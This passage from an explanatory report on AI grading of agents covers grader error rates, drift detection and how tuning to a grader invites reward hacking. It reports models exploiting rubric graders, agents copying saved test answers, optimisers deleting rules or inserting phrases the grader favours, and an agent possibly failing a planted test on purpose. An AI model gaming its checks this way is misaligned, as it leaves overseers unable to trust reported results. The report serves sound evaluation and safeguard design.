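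Combining graders helped on these conversations because their errors were in different directions. Requiring at least three of the four graders to accept a run reduced the comparison error to 0.5 points in retail and 2.7 in airline. On the coding patches, the errors were mostly in the same direction, and a majority vote still had an average error of 4.3 points.

### A test of closing messages

An agent's own summary could also lead a grader to mistake a failure for a success. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tests this with patches from 21 agents on 100 issues. Each grader judged the same patch in three forms: alone, with the agent's final message, and with a message the agent had written about another issue. The third form separates the effect of the message's content from the effect of adding any text.

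Adding the agent's own closing message changed false acceptance by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three intervals included zero, and the highest upper bound was 3.5 points. The unrelated messages made no clear difference either. Closing messages therefore can't explain the large differences between agents in the main experiment, where the graders didn't see them.

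Closing messages may matter more in customer service, where Advani's most accurate grader could not see them. In the coding test, the graders always had the patch itself to judge. A false claim about a refund may be more persuasive than a summary of a code change, so the shop could run the same three-part test on its own agent.

### Reusing the old version's error rates

Correcting the new version's pass rate with grader error rates measured on the old version can make the estimated gain less accurate. In the shop's example, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates gives the new version a success rate of (0.724 − 0.25)/0.65 = 72.9%. The estimated gain is then 2.9 points, which is further from the true gain than the uncorrected estimate of 1.9 points.

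The correction removes the shrinkage but divides the differential error by the Youden index, leaving an error of δ/*J*₁, which here is 3.2/0.65, or 4.9 points. For the coding agents, the correction raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The graders' typical Youden indices were 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by them multiplied errors by about three to five. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100% before the author's software limited it to that range.

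Some of that damage comes from noise in the error rates. In simulations without differential error, the correction multiplied the average comparison error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The damage also depends on the quality of the grader. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to judge, reusing old error rates raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that one grader, Gemma 4 31B, clearly reversed their ranking. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 21.8 points. The intervals for both of these estimates excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead, at 13.7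 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring the Youden index separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the team shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Even if it includes zero, sharing error rates may be unsafe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, with a true difference of 0.3 points, and the grader's Youden indices for them were similar. The correction with shared error rates still put the first model 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

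### Labelling both versions

A paired audit avoids the problem by collecting new labels for both versions. The shop would draw tasks at random, run the old and new agents on each, and obtain a reference label for every run. It would average the difference between the two labels across tasks. If it had graded both versions on all the other tasks, it could combine those verdicts with the labels using prediction-powered inference. Differential error doesn't bias this estimate, because the labels from the randomly drawn tasks measure the grader's error on both versions.

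The grader saves few labels. In audits of 80 tasks drawn from the coding data, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide with labels alone. Adding the grader with a tuned weight narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points, while giving the grader full weight widened it to 19.8. Labelling more of the tasks on which the grader gave the two versions different verdicts didn't help.

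The saving is small because similar versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't can reveal which is better, and those are often hard to judge. Suppose a grader makes a set of labels worth *g* times as many when estimating one version's success rate. If the two versions have equally variable results and the grader has no differential error, the labels are worth

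1 + (*g* − 1)(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*ₑ)

times as many for the comparison. Here *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same tasks, and *r*ₑ is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. The shop's grader made its labels worth 1.6 times as many for one version. If *r* is 0.6 and *r*ₑ is 0.2, the comparison gets a factor of only 1.3.

Detecting a small difference between versions takes many tasks. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference on future tasks, a team needs about 780 labelled pairs without a grader, or 610 with a grader as informative as those on AgentRewardBench. By the same formula, detecting the shop's 2-point loss without a grader would take about 4,900 pairs, more than most teams will label by hand. If the shop can't rule out a small loss,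 it has to decide whether the new version's other benefits justify the risk.

In the shop's case, code can label much of the audit, because the refunds table shows whether each version paid the right amount. People need to judge only what the agent promised. They should see the two versions' runs in random order, without knowing which version produced each.

More grader comparisons can't replace human labels. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a way to rank a new model by combining grader comparisons with past human comparisons. It proves that extra grader comparisons can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the human data.

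### What a frozen labelled set can detect

Many teams periodically regrade a fixed set of labelled runs. This is a good way to detect changes in the grader, which can happen without warning when a provider updates a model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that the runs and their human labels never change, so only a change in the grader can cause a lasting shift in the gap between its scores and the labels.

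Checking the set repeatedly creates a statistical problem, because every look is another chance of a false alarm. When Li tested for a change at the 5% level after every new score, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative treats each new score as a small bet that the grader has changed. To test for a drop in scores, the method multiplies together factors of the form

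1 + λ(*g*₀ − *g*),

where *g* is the gap between the grader's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *g*₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The team can therefore look as often as it likes. Li uses a higher threshold to cover several criteria and both directions.

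Li tested this on chat answers and text summaries by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labelled items, one of which was regraded after every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 simulations with chat answers and 50 of 60 with summaries. Detection typically took around 500 new items. With 50 labelled items regraded a quarter as often, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 simulations for each kind of text. Finding no change with a small labelled set is therefore weak evidence that the grader is the same.

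A frozen set is also useful when a team deliberately replaces its grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models as graders of machine-learning proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, and there was weaker evidence that the new version of Gemma was stricter. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed.

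Zhang and Yang advise that a team can recalibrate if scores shift but stay in the same order, needs to grade the old work again if the order changes, and shouldn't use the new grader for a task if most scores become identical. They estimate that about 200 grader calls are enough to tell these cases apart, but the labelled set should resemble the real work. Gemma's shift was much larger on their specially built examples than on ordinary proposals, and Mistral Small 3.2's scores still separated good work from bad in code reviews.

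A frozen set can't reveal the error in the shop's example. If the shop regrades its 200 labelled runs of the old agent, the grader will still accept about 25% of the bad runs and flag about 10% of the good ones. The shop can only discover that the grader accepts 35% of the new version's failures by labelling some of that version's runs.

The shop can add those newly labelled runs to the frozen set after each release and calculate a new baseline. It also has to relabel old runs when its rules change. If refunds start arriving within five business days, a reply that correctly promised ten last year is now wrong. An unchanged grader using the new policy would disagree with the old label and appear to have drifted.

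## What happens when agents are tuned to the grader?

Suppose the shop writes ten versions of the refund agent's prompt, grades runs of each, and keeps the version with the highest score. Every version actually succeeds in 70% of runs, and the grader wrongly flags 10% of those successful runs. Only the false-acceptance rate differs, ranging from 15% for the version whose failures are easiest to spot to 35% for the one whose failures are most convincing. The judged pass rates then range from 67.5% to 73.5%, and the shop picks the version with the most convincing failures. If it starts the next round of edits from that version, the failures may become even more convincing.

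A grader that accepts some bad runs makes the score somewhat too high when it tests one finished agent. Once a team or an automatic optimiser uses that score to choose between versions, a version can gain points just as well by getting bad runs accepted as by doing the job better, and the former is often easier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

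### The rise and fall of the true score

The standard measurements of this effect come from work on reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use these predictions as scores in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far a developer can optimize for such a score before the answers get worse. Because human labels were too expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels to act as the graders.

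As tuning went on, the smaller grader's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the grader picks one, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original output (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence), and α and β depend on the grader. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger graders and more training data raised the gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

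Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that for each point gained on the grader's score, the expected true quality rises by

Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

of a point. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but it is still progress. A falling gold score needs something else, such as an error that the model can learn to repeat.

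### Training with rubric graders

A model can overfit to its grader even when the grader uses a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against written criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on a separate benchmark. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak. Sonnet makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in either grader couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

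Yang and colleagues tried to make the target less predictable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. When they dropped about half the criteria each time, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4, so most of it remained.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked at regular intervals which individual criteria the training grader had newly begun to mark as met. They then calculated the share of these that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

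A better grader did not solve the other problem, the rubric. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4%. The panel consists of models, so people might not share that preference. Training had made the answers more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised saying something false. Likewise, if the shop tuned its agent with only the refund rubric's criteria on amount and timing, nothing would discourage the agent from adding a voucher.

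Deliberately adding a bias to the reward shows the cause more directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave answers a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising themselves or using certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the other two, it rarely produced the rewarded feature, and no exploitation appeared. Ordinary training raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

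All of these models wrote single answers, and there is less evidence about agents that use tools. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in a simulated phone-like environment, reports that an agent trained against its verifier, which includes a model grader, learned to produce output that the grader wrongly passed. Adding another check stopped this.

### Which errors become targets

A grader's error rate is a poor predictor of how well the grader will hold up when agents are tuned to it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained coding models while randomly inverting the test results for some groups of answers. When they inverted up to 20% of groups, the final score was within about one point of the score from training with correct results. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses in both cases. More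 importantly, the errors were random, and Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't represent a grader with persistent blind spots.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of grader error on a task where code can calculate the true score. A model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action, citing the facts that mattered. Training on the true score raised that score from 0.731 to 0.871. One faulty grader checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient for the decision, so citing extra facts never lowered the score. When trained on this grader, the model learned to cite eight facts where three were enough. Its score from the faulty grader reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667. Random errors only slowed learning, and a language-model grader did no harm. The faulty grader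 did damage again in later runs, but the amount varied widely.

A model can learn to exploit a grader's blind spot only if it sometimes produces the flaw that the grader misses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore multiplied how often the model produced each flaw before training by how often the grader accepted it at that point. Models learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest product emerged first in all 12, while the flaw that the grader accepted most often emerged first in only 6. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the models' training data to get this result, because a model without planted flaws did not learn to exploit its grader within 300 steps.

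The shop can do the same multiplication for its grader, which catches 90% of wrong dates and 30% of invented promises. If 15% of runs contain a wrong date and 5% an invented promise, the grader misses wrong dates in 1.5% of runs and invented promises in 3.5%. Tuning is therefore more likely to spread invented promises, although wrong dates are three times as common. The experiments used small models and maths problems, so this calculation is a reason to look at promises first, rather than a forecast of what tuning will do.

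Choosing a grader by its agreement rate can mean choosing one that is easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a grader that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers with another that was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one, because the more accurate grader more often accepted the particular flaws the models produced.

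People can also write text specifically to sway a grader. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that, under rubrics written by eleven models, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one in 8–26% of 150 cases.

### Tuning prompts

Most teams that build agents edit prompts rather than train models, and tuning a prompt to a grader can bring real gains. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) let an optimiser rewrite the prompts of an agent that produces reports with citations. The optimiser read the agent's runs and the grader's comments on 24 tasks, and used another 24 to choose the best prompt. The score (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.202 on the second 24 tasks, and by 0.079 on 500 tasks about topics the optimiser had not seen.

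Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to the training questions, but the list did not raise scores even on those questions, so it does not explain the gap. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the luckiest prompt on a small sample with a noisy grader. The useful part of the prompt was a set of ordinary rules, such as checking that a page supports the exact claim. A prompt with only those rules recovered about 57% of the gain, though that estimate is imprecise.

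The form of the grader's feedback also mattered. The score on new topics rose by 0.075 when the grader commented on each aspect of a citation, but fell by 0.021 when it gave only one overall number. There were only two optimisation runs of each kind, but the difference is plausible because a single number doesn't show which aspects need fixing.

### Failures in a working system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes what went wrong over several months of automatic prompt tuning at one organisation. It covers ten test suites, nine for contracts and compliance and one for code quality. It groups the failures into four classes: biased graders, faults in the metric or testing software, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better). It reports eleven types of failure across these classes but lists twelve.

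In one case, an optimiser rewriting the prompt of a grader that scored code from 1 to 5 replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the grader returned text that the testing software couldn't read, and the software silently entered a 3 for every quality. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the original grader's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software selected the placeholder prompt as the best. A person noticed the failure, which the software would have prevented by treating an unreadable answer as an error instead of scoring it 3.

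In a compliance suite, the grader favoured explanations that contained certain standard phrases. The optimiser instructed the agent to include these phrases in every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. Elsewhere, a data-processing bug had marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the grader counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

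These incidents show that a fault that would otherwise have spoiled only one test result can permanently change the agent. They don't establish how common such failures are, because they are single incidents in private systems that all used one family of models.

### The limits of rewriting a rubric

An obvious response is to improve the grader's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of such revisions for the code-quality grader, which scored 54 code directories.

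| Round | Change | Exact matches with the reference score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score cap for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score cap for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved nothing. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and made the grader write its reasons before its score. A language model writes its output in order, so reasons written after the score can justify it but not change it. The shop's refund rubric already asks for the quote and the reason before the verdict.

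The gain is uncertain because it is only three more matches than the original rubric and five more than round 5, and each round was run only once. Even if those five directories were the only ones that changed, a standard paired test could not quite rule out chance. The lower average error is more encouraging.

Senior engineers provided the reference scores for 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average provided the other 39. For most of the suite, the table therefore shows how well one model agrees with another. The study reports that its grader matched 80% of the scores on a 15-directory tuning set but only 52% on the full suite, and attributes the drop to overfitting. If the tuning set is the 15 directories that engineers scored, the grader matched about 41% of the rest, and the switch from engineers' scores to a model's could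 explain part of the drop.

The plateau also concerns scores for broad qualities such as robustness, so it doesn't contradict the better results from experts who wrote criteria about definite facts. A team that has rewritten a vague criterion three times without improvement should probably replace it with narrower questions or check part of it with code.

### Safeguards and their gaps

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* still recommends graders, arguing that nothing else can assess open-ended output at scale. That is hard to dispute for prompt tuning. The search by Lumer and colleagues used 240 graded runs, and one person spending half an hour on each would need 120 hours. But the argument applies only to what code can't check, and it supports using graders but not letting them make the final decision.

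In the study's system, code can therefore overrule the models. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply it. Code first rejects any draft that adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or breaks the output format. If the reviewer then approves the change, the code reruns the tests and reverts the change if the pass rate drops. The study reports that the system rejected or reverted 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Six of these had passed review but made the agent worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

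Code finds only the faults that someone thought to list. The rerun has a further weakness, which is that in some suites the pass rate comes from a grader. In those suites, the change that added the favoured phrases would have passed easily. Checks on real outcomes are better protection. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind Gaia2, compared two verifiers on 450 runs with human labels. Of the runs that a model grader passed by itself, 53% had succeeded. When strict checks of the agent's actions were added, 99% of the runs that passed had succeeded.

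Held-out cases, which the optimiser never sees, expose prompts that work only on the tuning cases, but there need to be many of them. In the field study's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The study treats this as evidence of a real improvement, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is only two more passes. Lumer and colleagues' experiment is far more convincing because it used 500 tasks.

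Testing on new cases doesn't help if the error is in the grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising on prompts the model had never trained on, because the grader overrated the model's new habits there too. A second grader that plays no part in tuning can reveal some of this, as Sonnet did for Yang and colleagues. But it will miss any error both graders share, and a disagreement between them may only reflect a difference in strictness. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned to a lenient grader did better with a strict grader than prompts tuned to a strict grader did with a lenient one.

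Some teams plant test cases that no honest run can pass. The field study did this by accident when a faulty case expected the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. Several runs passed it because the agents had found saved results from earlier tests and copied the answers. They scored 47 out of 47 with those files and 68.1% without them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) deliberately uses coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and reports that leading models often do. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values where an honest agent has no reason to look, so that testers can detect cheating when an agent repeats one.

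For the shop, such a case could have a reference answer of $73.19 for the $80 kettle. An agent that refunds $73.19 has almost certainly seen the answer file. This method detects leaked answers, but not an agent that has learned which phrases the grader rewards. An agent that recognises the case could also fail it on purpose.

Of these safeguards, only fresh human labels on the tuned agent's runs directly measure whether people agree that the agent improved. They are too imprecise to confirm a small gain, but labels on 200 random runs of each version would easily reveal that a jump from 23% to 80% was false.

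Labels also lose their value if the team uses them to choose the next version, since they then become part of the target. A team that tunes continuously therefore needs new labels for each round. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a system that keeps retraining its reward model on the agent's latest runs, but calls robustness under sustained tuning an open problem. Someone should also read what each round of tuning removed from the prompt. Anyone who did so would have noticed the deleted tax rules, regardless of the labels.
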